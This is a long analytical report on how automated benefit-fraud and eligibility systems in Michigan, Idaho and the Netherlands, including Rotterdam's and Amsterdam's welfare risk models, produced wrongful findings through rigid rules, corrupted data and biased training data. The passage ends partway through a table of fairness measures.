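Nobody tested this account in court, because the claimants had dropped their case against SAS and did not respond to its motion. The contract required the software to send cases to queues in MiDAS according to their scores, and a predictive model may have been running during those 11 weeks. If it was, its scores may have helped select some cases, but the logic trees would still have decided them.

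In their defence, the other two contractors called auto-adjudication a "myth" because the software "did not use any form" of artificial intelligence. Lawson replied that they had missed the point, since the claimants were complaining about the rigid use of fixed rules.

### What the 93% figure measures

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The state later re-examined some of them. If it reviewed 22,000, as Blake reports, the 93% error rate means that about 20,500 of those findings were wrong. The state had no obvious reason to exaggerate the errors in its own work.

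The 93% is the share of findings that were wrong, not the false positive rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of innocent people whose claims the software checked. If there were a million, 20,500 false accusations would be a rate of about 2%. If there were 200,000, it would be about 10%. The claimants added to the confusion by calling the 93% a "margin of error rate" in their complaint.

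"Wrong" here means that there was no fraud. Some of these people may still have received too much money by mistake.

The 93% error rate also may not apply to all 53,633 cases. The state reviewed findings that the software had issued automatically, and the rate may have been different where employees took part. If 93% of all the cases had been wrong, almost 50,000 findings would have been false. That is more than the usual estimate of about 40,000 people wrongly accused, but one person could have several findings.

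A state audit found that judges upheld only 8% of the agency's misrepresentation findings on appeal, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*. The other 92% of claimants were not necessarily innocent, because that group includes cases that judges changed or sent back to the agency. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so these results may not represent all of the agency's findings. The agency won only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud, so its record was poor in general but much worse when it alleged fraud.

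Michigan later included an error limit in a contract for detecting Medicaid fraud. The 2017 contract set up a trial in which SAS would alert the state to suspicious payments to Medicaid providers. The state could end the trial after six months if it judged at least 40% of the alerts to be false positives or not worth pursuing. The court opinions describe no such limit for MiDAS.

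## What goes wrong when new software reads old records?

MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, partly to make data more accurate, according to OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). But it looked for fraud in claims going back to 2007, so it relied on information that staff had gathered for a different system.

Data conversion is the transfer of records to a new system. Engineers write a rule for each old field that gives its place in the new database, then copy the data. If a field has no rule, its contents aren't copied, and a faulty rule can put a value in the wrong place. Scanned letters and faxes are harder to move because they are pictures, with no fields to copy.

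Much of the public evidence about Michigan's conversion comes from documents that the Detroit Free Press obtained under the state's freedom of information law. The newspaper's 2017 article also appeared in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

### Records lost in the move

In August 2013 a landscaping worker quit his job and told the agency so. The agency denied him benefits, as it usually does when someone quits. MiDAS started less than two months later, and the agency accused him of fraud. At his hearing, the agency's representative confirmed that the worker had reported quitting and conceded that he had committed no fraud. Administrative Law Judge Winston Wheaton threw out the finding in April 2014 and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS.

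That July another judge, Nancy Bondar, dismissed a fraud allegation because of "the MiDAS system's inability to read fact-finding information". In other cases from that spring and summer, claimants disproved the accusation at their hearings with their own records. They had already sent the agency those records, but nobody had considered them.

Some of the agency's own decisions had disappeared too. One seasonal worker listed two dependants on her June 2013 claim, which entitled her to some benefits, but the agency left them out and denied the claim. Judge Carl Ratliff overturned the denial in August 2014 without seeing the original calculation, which the agency could not find "because it predates MiDAS". In May 2015 a supervisor took another claimant's appeal, dating from June 2013, away from a judge and sent it back to the agency. The old computer system had processed the decision, and the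 agency could not re-create it for a hearing.

Missing evidence usually hurts the person challenging a decision. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithms and found that challengers with some access to the evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart thinks the gap almost certainly reflects differences in which cases reach that point. In Michigan, missing records sometimes left the agency unable to support its accusations, but this helped only claimants who appealed.

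In May 2014 CSG, the consultant on the project, reported that two employees were working on earned-income cases from the old system and that the source documents were often "no longer available". By September, old-system cases made up 33% of the agency's workload.

When the Free Press asked whether the conversion had failed, the agency neither confirmed nor denied it. A spokesman called this "a very technical question" and hoped to answer that day, but never did. The agency's representatives had already admitted errors at hearings, so it is fairly certain that some records never reached the part of MiDAS that needed them. The number of false findings this caused is unknown. MiDAS's logic trees would have accused innocent people even with complete records.

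DiJuana Davis and her children lost Medicaid in 2019 after Tennessee launched an eligibility system built by Deloitte. In a legal declaration, a state official acknowledged that the conversion of records to the new system had "incorrectly merged" the family with another one, and also cited a worker's typing error from 2017 (Pradhan and Liss, *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*). The state and Deloitte had designed the conversion rules together. Davis later regained coverage, but she became pregnant and developed a serious complication before she could rebook the surgeries she needed.

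Michigan will have to convert its unemployment records again. In *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a response to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency complained that MiDAS, then ten years old, was an "aging system" that was hard to change. The agency had already chosen a contractor to replace the system.

### Documents the new system could not open

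Some of the unread documents arrived after MiDAS started. A claimant in Marquette faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in FileNet, a separate system for scanned documents. Judge Elizabeth Haugen reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015, writing that MiDAS could not read anything in FileNet, "so the information was never processed". CSG had reported four months earlier that the scanning software was "not fully integrated with MiDAS".

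This fault mainly affected people who replied by post or fax. In Michigan, an unopened fax could have the same effect as no reply and lead to a fraud finding. A safe rule would have required someone to search FileNet before the agency recorded that a claimant had not answered.

### Fields that meant something else

Even perfectly copied records can cause errors if the new software interprets a field differently from the staff who filled it in. Suppose clerks leave the earnings box empty when they have not yet checked a claimant's wages. If the new software reads an empty box as zero, it will later find a discrepancy with the employer's report, although the claimant never declared zero earnings.

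Robodebt's software treated every full-year entry in the tax data as a full year's work, even though such an entry could also mean that the employer had given no dates.

The evidence from Michigan is less direct. Hyon Pak wrote his 2012 questionnaire answers for people to read, but an employee typed them into MiDAS and they led to fraud findings. Staff who opened a converted earned-income case could see that someone had once raised a question, but often had no documents showing why.

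Another claimant's benefits ran out in October 2013, and he opened a new claim that month without registering for work, as the law required. The agency paid him until February 2014 anyway, then accused him of fraud. A claims examiner told Judge Marten Garn that "somehow in the transition from the old claim to the new claim" the system had failed to detect that he hadn't registered. The software may have carried over the registration from the old claim, or it may have failed to check. Garn called the agency's evidence "laughable", since failing to register doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting benefits.

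### When old records become training data

A faulty record usually causes a rules engine to get one person's case wrong, but it can cause errors in everyone's case when a machine learning component learns from all the records together. Old records also reflect whom officials chose to investigate, a problem in the Dutch childcare case.

Idaho provides a well-documented example of faulty training data. Its Medicaid programme pays for care at home or in the community for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, such as help with eating or using the toilet, and software calculates a budget that limits the person's care. After the state cut some budgets in 2011, participants sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

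The state had built the formula with regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past cases. An earlier order in the lawsuit, *Preliminary Injunction*, required the state to share the data from its "regression analyses for creating the budget tool". In simplified form:

budget = constant + (weight × answer) for each question, added up

For one participant in 2011–12, the software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. The result was $30,167.94 before the other adjustments.

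By this measure the budget tool was a learned component, though a very simple one. It did not keep learning, and like a rules engine it always gave the same answer for the same input. Anyone could check the addition, but the reason for subtracting $3,190.68 was not in any law or policy, because the figure came from the records.

Those records were in poor condition, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016).

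| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After staff discarded plainly wrong records | About 2,212 |
| After staff removed others with unknown Medicaid numbers, unbelievable details or incomplete payments | 998 |
| Records that the statistical software could use | 733 |

One discarded record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The last 265 records to drop out did so because they lacked data from the needs assessment, but the department did not look into why at the time. Judge Lynn Winmill put the total loss at 66%, which roughly matches the share lost after the first cut. The loss was 79% of the original 3,512 records.

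The state argued that the remaining 733 records were still a statistically significant sample, but a large enough sample can still differ from the records that were lost. The state's own analyst, Derrick Snow, found that the region around Caldwell had too few records for its size, and blamed a "transition in database recordkeeping" there. A change to one region's database had therefore affected a formula that set budgets across the whole state.

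Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors pointed to substantial unknown ones. Staff can easily spot an error like a $24 million budget, but not a plausible total that leaves out some bills. Suppose ten people with identical needs each cost $40,000 a year, but two of their records are missing half the bills. The average in the data is then $36,000, and a formula fitted to it would give each of the ten people $4,000 too little, including the eight whose records are correct.

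### How accurate was the Idaho formula?

State officials estimated that the formula gave too little money to between 10% and 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. Until the state abolished the process, participants could ask for a person to reconsider their budgets, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. That percentage doesn't apply to all budgets, because people with the worst budgets were the most likely to ask.

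The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed, but Winmill wrote that "averages do not negate specifics". A standard regression's overestimates and underestimates cancel out in total, so a good average is weak evidence that individual budgets are right.

The department knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. Jean Christensen, a programme manager, testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing and improving the formula during the lawsuit over it. As a result, the department used the formula every day without monitoring it.

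On 28 March 2016, Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, in breach of their constitutional right to due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, so he did not impose a new one. Instead, he gave the state 90 days to submit plans to:

- improve the formula and test it regularly;
- let participants use the assessor's scoring booklet in appeals, from which the state had excluded it, citing the publisher's copyright and confidentiality concerns;
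- secure a competent person to help each participant before confirming a budget cut;
- define "health and safety", the standard that participants had to meet to get a higher budget.

Idaho later agreed to replace the formula, aiming to finish within 24 months. The court eventually set a deadline of June 2022, which the state missed. The publisher of its chosen replacement refused to release the user's manual, then stopped working with Idaho after the court ruled that participants must be able to see it in some instances. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt, mainly for delaying the project without asking the court, but acknowledged its "serious and significant efforts". In the meantime, participants could keep their budgets from before the formula if these were higher, which amounts to a partial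 rollback.

The replacement had still not arrived in 2026. That year the legislature took back part of a pay rise for care providers, and some lawmakers said the money had been meant partly for the new tool, according to News From The States.

### The Medicaid errors of 2026

The errors NPR reported in July 2026 look similar to claimants, but they appear to be ordinary software or data faults. Marie Noon, a disabled former bank manager in Michigan, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 under a programme for disabled people who work. The state should have counted only half her earnings. Its eligibility system did not register her as disabled, so it used the wrong income formula and rejected her in September. She won coverage only in January, after paying hundreds of dollars for medicines.

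If the income limit were $2,500 a month, a disabled worker earning $4,000 would qualify because only $2,000 of those earnings would count. If the worker's record wrongly showed no disability, the software would work as designed but apply the rule for workers without disabilities, counting all $4,000 and putting the worker over the limit. Noon's lawyer believes Michigan already had the information it needed, but the state and Deloitte, which runs the system, declined to answer detailed questions about her case.

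In Texas in 2023, a young woman with Down syndrome was wrongly enrolled in a plan that covered only cancer screening and family planning. The state admitted the error but denied that she had lost Medicaid coverage. Her lawyer disputes that denial. Advocates in Michigan reported similar enrolments in 2024. Deloitte told reporters that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials", and Michigan denied any widespread problem.

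These reports contain no evidence of a learned component. If the cause is a missing disability entry or badly ordered rules, programmers can trace and correct it without changing anyone else's result. Michigan made such a change in January 2025, and its system must now check every other kind of coverage before it can approve the limited plan. The state says it was not correcting an error. Repairing Idaho's formula is different because new weights would change budgets throughout the programme.

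These systems must now also apply the 2025 federal law, whose main Medicaid provisions were due to start after the November 2026 elections. Many of the new restrictions exempt disabled people, so a wrong disability entry could now subject someone to rules that should not apply to them. *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2025) reported that senators had opened an inquiry into the contractors. Wrong disability entries would also cause errors in a machine learning component. If Michigan had trained a model on its Medicaid decisions in the autumn of 2025, the data would have labeled Noon's rejection as correct.

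## What did the Dutch childcare benefit model learn, and what harm did it cause?

The Dutch benefits office trained its model on the results of checks by its own staff, whereas Idaho fitted its formula to damaged records. The Dutch model could therefore learn the staff's habits as well as the parents' mistakes. Of the three main cases, only the Dutch one is known to have used machine learning.

The Netherlands pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high incomes to 96% for the lowest. It pays in advance, and after the year ends the benefits office (Toeslagen, then part of the tax authority) works out the final amount and reclaims any excess. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some had made a small mistake, and others had done nothing wrong. The cabinet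 resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### How the model scored a claim

The best descriptions of the model come from a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, and a 2021 letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën), *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*.

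Staff at the benefits office built the model in 2013 for two payments, childcare benefit and rent benefit. They ran it every month from April 2013 to November 2019. It was a retrofit to the office's payment system, whose rules engine already calculated what each family should get. A month's work went like this:

1. The rules engine applied the legal conditions to new and changed claims and drafted a decision on each.
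2. The model gave each draft a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the claim contained an error.
3. The office passed the highest-scoring claims to its staff, leaving out some whose families already had, for example, an objection or complaint under way.
4. Staff compared each claim with the legal requirements. If something looked wrong they asked the parents for documents, and then approved, changed or stopped the benefit.
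5. The system turned the remaining drafts into formal decisions and paid them.

The score came from a scorecard that gave points for a few dozen indicators, including income, existing debts to the benefits office, whether the parent was single, the number of children, the type of childcare and the distance between home and childcare. Training could set a cut-off, so that a distance above, say, 10 kilometres raised the score. Other answers lowered it, such as a higher income, which the ministry confirmed to journalists, according to the magazine LINDA.

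The average claim scored 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. According to the ministry, the number of high-scoring claims that staff checked each month depended on how many staff were free. This fits better than the data protection authority's description of staff checking the 100 highest-scoring claims a month. That can't have been a fixed number, because the office eventually selected about 26,000 childcare claims this way, an average of more than 300 a month.

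A high score on a new claim delayed the first payment, and parents sometimes waited months for it. On an existing claim, the office kept paying the old amount and held back only the increase the parents had asked for. Amnesty writes more broadly that selection suspended payments, but according to the ministry, this was true only of new claims.

The model was "self-learning" only in the sense that staff retrained it on new examples from time to time. It did not update itself after each claim. Each retraining produced a new scorecard, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight of them, dating from March 2016 to April 2019. Amnesty calls the model a black box, which it was for parents and caseworkers, because caseworkers received the claims without the scores or the reasons. But anybody with a scorecard could read how many points each answer earned.

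### How a model learns whom officials used to check

The office trained the model on thousands of claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. At first these came mainly from earlier manual checks. Later the office added claims that the model itself had selected and some picked at random.

Data from past checks can mislead a model even if every judgement in it is right. Suppose that Dutch and foreign parents both make mistakes in 10% of claims. Before the model exists, officials check 100 Dutch parents at random and find 10 errors. They check 100 foreign parents only after tip-offs, and because tips are often right, they find 40. In the training data, foreign parents appear four times as likely to make mistakes. Unless the data also record the tip-offs, the model can't account for their effect.

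The model then selects 100 claims a month for staff to check, all from foreign parents because they score higher. Without tip-offs to guide them, staff find errors in only 10% of these claims. The office adds the results to the training data.

| Training data | Errors among foreign parents checked | Errors among Dutch parents checked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
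| After 1 month | 50 of 200 (25%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| After 5 months | 90 of 600 (15%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| After 9 months | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The estimate for foreign parents falls towards the truth but never reaches it, so the model keeps selecting them for checks. After nine months, staff have checked ten times as many foreign parents as Dutch ones, although the two groups were equally honest and careful. Random checks of both groups would correct the estimate much sooner, so the office's randomly selected claims were the right remedy, provided there were enough of them. Dutch cities that later built their own risk scores faced the same problem.

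The real model changed in a similar way. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, it gave less and less weight to a lack of Dutch citizenship as it received more examples of correct claims by foreign parents. The ministry also suggests that clearer guidance, some of it in other languages, had reduced the number of real mistakes. Both explanations fit the published facts.

Random checks cannot repair a second fault, which lies in the judgements themselves. Staff lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the claims that the model selected, as the benefits office reported in its own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). That makes the model look accurate. But the study also followed 600 of the selected childcare claims through the files. Staff had written to 448 of the families for information, and 221 had sent no reply or an incomplete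 one. Only 71 of those 221 got a reminder. (The office chose the 600 to cover every kind of outcome, so these proportions may not hold for all selected claims.)

The ministry admits that it wrongly corrected the benefit when parents did not send documents or the office failed to record them properly. If staff then filed these claims as examples of incorrect claims, as the ministry's description of the training implies, the model was partly learning which parents do not answer letters. Robodebt and MiDAS also treated a failure to reply as evidence against people, but through a written rule that a lawyer could find and challenge. In the Dutch model, that assumption would have been spread across the weights of a few dozen indicators.

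### Dutch citizenship, yes or no

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, so a Swede and a Ghanaian got the same points on this indicator. Its use for childcare benefit is documented from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority says the model had included it since 2013, but nobody documented the earlier training.

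Staff included the indicator partly because a criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Staff also believed from experience that foreign applicants made more mistakes. The deputy National Ombudsman questioned the indicator as early as 2013.

The May 2018 scorecard added 8 points for one value of the nationality field and subtracted 1 for the other. The 8 points presumably went to foreign applicants, because lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score. Applicants whose nationality was missing or unknown also got 8 points, so an empty field could count against a parent too.

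Nationality affects the right to childcare benefit only in combination with residence. A German registered with a Dutch municipality could qualify just as a Dutch parent could, yet got the higher score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory because the office could have used an indicator for lawful residence instead. Computable reports that the authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the office's handling of nationality data.

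The authority did not find that the office had discriminated by race or ethnic origin, because nationality alone does not reveal either. Amnesty disagrees and calls the model racial profiling, arguing that nationality can be part of ethnicity under human rights law. Both agree that foreign parents faced more checks because they were foreign, and the scorecards support this.

In 2019, after nationality had been removed from the childcare model, officials looked at the 1,000 highest scores from one month and found that people without Dutch citizenship were still overrepresented. So were single parents, city dwellers, families with incomes below €20,000 and families using many hours of childcare. An accurate model would also produce some of this pattern, because poorer families get larger benefits and can make larger errors. But an analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, "leeftijd-BSN",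 had also had a discriminatory effect. The name suggests that it measured how long a person had held a Dutch citizen service number, and an adult with a recent number has usually just arrived in the country.

The Dutch Ministry of Finance concedes that the model may have become biased. The office evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results, but did not properly examine whom the model selected until late 2019.

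### Searches that people ran by hand

The benefits office also found suspects without the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to look for organised fraud, often at childcare providers. When the police, a health service or another department sent a tip about a provider, staff pulled the records of the parents who used it. They listed the parents' nationalities in a table because they thought a group from one background might point to organised abuse. They then met to decide what to do next, relying mainly on experience because there was no fixed policy.

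In 2014 the benefits office also ran two searches based on nationality. One followed the discovery by tax officials of false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, all filed from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. In response, the benefits office retrieved the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,047 who had claimed childcare benefit. Its own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. Amnesty writes that the office investigated all 6,047. The tax authority says it took no further action against them, but the data protection authority could not confirm this. In the other search, the office listed all 363 Bulgarians who had claimed childcare benefit over seven months, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters.

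People designed these searches and chose the nationalities. CAF staff sometimes looked up the model's scores for parents already under suspicion, but the tax authority says they did not use the model to pick cases. That statement deserves some caution, because in 2017 the authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch claimants' second nationalities, and later admitted that this was wrong. Still, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes cases that began with tips, and none that began with a score.

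Staff also gave people lasting labels. In rent benefit, a caseworker could mark someone as high risk so that staff would check later changes by hand. In childcare benefit, the most damaging label was "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which prevented parents from repaying in instalments. According to Amnesty, the office gave this label automatically, without looking into intent, to parents it had already marked as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000.

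### Losing the whole benefit over a small error

The debts were large because of how officials read the law. A parent had to sign a contract with the childcare provider and pay part of the cost. If a signature was missing, or the parent had paid slightly too little or too late, the office could take back everything it had paid.

In this invented example, two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year, and each fails to pay the last €100 of its own share.

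| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs covered | 96% | One third |
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €4,000 |
| Family's own share | €480 | €8,000 |
| Debt if the benefit shrinks in proportion | €96 | €33 |
| Debt if the whole benefit is lost | €11,520 | €4,000 |

The same €100 costs the poorer family nearly three times as much, because it had received more help. Both debts are above the €3,000 threshold, so either family would also lose the right to pay in instalments if a caseworker had marked it as fraudulent.

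Not every check ended this way. Among the childcare claims that the model selected, the office recovered an average of 45% of the benefit. But the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so parents who appealed had little chance of winning. The office also had a reason to reclaim as much as it could, because its fraud work had to bring in enough to cover its costs.

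This reading also affected the model, because its training examples counted any claim that broke the strict rules as incorrect, whether the family had invented a child or forgotten a signature. The ministry notes that errors were more common among parents who paid only a small share of the costs, who were the low-income parents with the most to lose. It lists that share among the indicators that best separated correct claims from incorrect ones.

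### How many families?

Published totals run from a few thousand to more than 80,000 because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 42,000 | Parents who had come forward as victims by June 2021 |
| 19,000 | Those among them who had by then received at least €30,000 |
| About 70,000 | Children whom the government was compensating by June 2021 |
| About 26,000 | Childcare claims that the model selected for a check |
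| More than 80,000 | People whom the model selected, for childcare or rent benefit |
| About 5,500 | People whom the model selected and whom the government also recognised as victims |

The first figure includes people whose cases the government had not yet assessed, and more parents have since applied for compensation. The number of people selected is larger than the number affected by the scandal because most of those selected claimed rent benefit.

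The model selected at most 29% of the recognised victims, even counting only the 19,000 the government had paid by June 2021. The real share must be lower, because the government has recognised more victims since, and the model selected some of the 5,500 only over their rent. So most of the recognised victims got into trouble in some other way.

The figure may also leave out people who were harmed. A parent who waited three months for a first payment and fell behind on the rent may never have qualified as a victim. Amnesty International said it did not know how many people the model had harmed, because parents never learned why the office had selected them (*Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, a set of questions and answers about Amnesty's report).

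### Was it the algorithm or the law?

In the text of its report, Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. Its questions and answers list risk profiling as one government error among many and note that white Dutch parents were also victims. Accounts abroad often present the scandal as the story of a racist algorithm, and the title of Amnesty's report encourages that.

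The Dutch parliament investigated twice. The first committee reported in December 2020, called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and blamed the tax authority, lawmakers and the courts. The second, in 2024, looked at fraud policy more widely and criticized the model more strongly. It found that the office had not corrected for statistical bias, had passed on risk scores and unlawfully processed data, and had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. It concluded that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

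The best defence of the model comes from the benefits office's 2024 study, which compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 from other kinds of checks. It found no sign that staff had treated the model's selections more harshly. If anything, they were more lenient. They telephoned about 140 of the families or their providers or landlords, against 83 in the other group. Among childcare parents who had not fully answered a letter, 32% of those the model selected got a reminder, against 7% of the others. An earlier study by the accountancy firm PwC found that sharing the model and its scores with other agencies had not directly caused any benefit to be cut.

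This defence has several weaknesses. The office was studying its own conduct, although two outside professors reviewed the work. It also admitted that its comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. Most importantly, it compared how staff treated people after selection and did not examine whether the model had selected the right people. If every check was harsh, being selected was itself harmful, and the model selected foreign and poor parents more often.

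However, the evidence suggests that the law and the people who applied it caused most of the financial damage, and that the model caused part of the inequality in who suffered it. Free staff time set the number of checks, so without the model the office would probably have checked about as many families, only different ones. It already had another method, checking the families with the largest benefits, which also falls heavily on poor families. Even a perfectly fair selection would have ruined families under the all-or-nothing reading of the law. If the law had reclaimed only the unpaid €100, the same biased model would have caused delays, unfair suspicion and small debts.

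It is probably impossible to find out how large that part was. The benefits office says it can no longer reconstruct why the model selected particular people, and it has not tried to reassess the individual files, because the rules and the available information may have changed since.

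## Can an agency build a fair risk score for benefit claims?

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each built a risk score for the basic income support that Dutch cities pay. Rotterdam used its score for four years, and it rated mothers and migrants as higher risk. Amsterdam tried to avoid those faults and spent years testing its score, but dropped it within months of using it on real applicants in a trial. Journalists obtained both models, so outsiders could check how they worked.

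### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consulting company Accenture had helped build. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some had to show bank statements, and others had home visits where investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code. It also got the training data, which the city had accidentally left in the source code of some charts.

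Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions about a person. Nobody can read 500 trees the way anyone could read the points for each answer on the national childcare scorecard.

The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood and relationship history. About 20 concerned language. Others were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance. One field used a number to record the language a person spoke. Many people had a 0 in this field, and the city admitted it did not understand what the 0 meant. The model still used the field, and people with a 0 were overrepresented among the high scores.

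The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, labelling each "yes fraud" or "no fraud" and counting honest mistakes as fraud. About half the people in this data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of recipients the city picked at random. Some past investigations had followed anonymous tips or targeted particular groups, so the data had the same fault as the national childcare model's data. It also included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher risk scores.

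To isolate the effect of one trait, the journalists made two copies of the data, changed that trait for everybody and scored both copies. They counted the top tenth of scores as high risk.

| Everyone in the first copy | Everyone in the second copy | How many times as likely the first copy was to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks poor Dutch | Speaks good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Passed it 720 days ago | More than 1.5 |
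| Woman | Man | 1.25 |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 |

This is strong evidence that the model raised risk scores because of language and gender themselves. It is weaker evidence that the model flagged people wrongly, because the journalists did not have investigation results for each group. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on Dutch forms, an accurate model would also flag them more often.

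Rotterdam's code included a test of whether the model flagged too many people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it never used the test. The city later found bias through other internal checks. It changed the inputs four times, failed to remove the bias and suspended the model in 2021.

### How Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. It scored new welfare applications rather than current recipients. A caseworker normally decides which applications to send to investigators, and more than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to do this first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Amsterdam hoped to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's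 High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score. It had 15 inputs, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

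The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. As in Rotterdam, this made errors look far more common than they were. More than half the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The model treated nationalities unequally even though it did not use nationality. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. Those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Lighthouse Reports, which later had the city run further tests on the real data, confirmed these results.

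The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few agencies do before they launch a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found errors in 40 of the Western applications and 60 of the non-Western ones. Reweighting could count each Western error as 5/4 of a case and each non-Western error as 5/6, so that each group has a weighted total of 50 errors. Swapping these weights for the correct applications would give each group a total of 50 there too. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to treat traits associated with a non-Western nationality as warning signs.

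On past data, the corrected model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and the city found it 20% more accurate than its caseworkers. In the *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Some people thought no correction would be enough. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a city committee that includes welfare recipients, asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model with equal results for migrants as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts.

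### What the live pilot caught

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

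Neither problem had shown up in past data. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will predict many suspicious cases among new applicants. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the 0.56 cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The city had adjusted the model to close a gap it measured among one year's applicants, and that adjustment may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023.

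Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot wrongly flagged 100 people, a 22% gap would mean 55 women and 45 men. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model had no bias, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. With 300 people wrongly flagged, it would still occur about one time in ten. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the correction was unreliable than that the model had become biased against women.

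The official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting company Deloitte.

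The pilot missed a bias against full-time parents. The journalists found that the model also wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. The city had not checked parents as a group.

### Why two fair-sounding measures conflict

Amsterdam had to choose what "fair" meant before it could test for it. These are the figures for its original model, before reweighting, as calculated by Lighthouse Reports:

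| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (share of innocent people flagged) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
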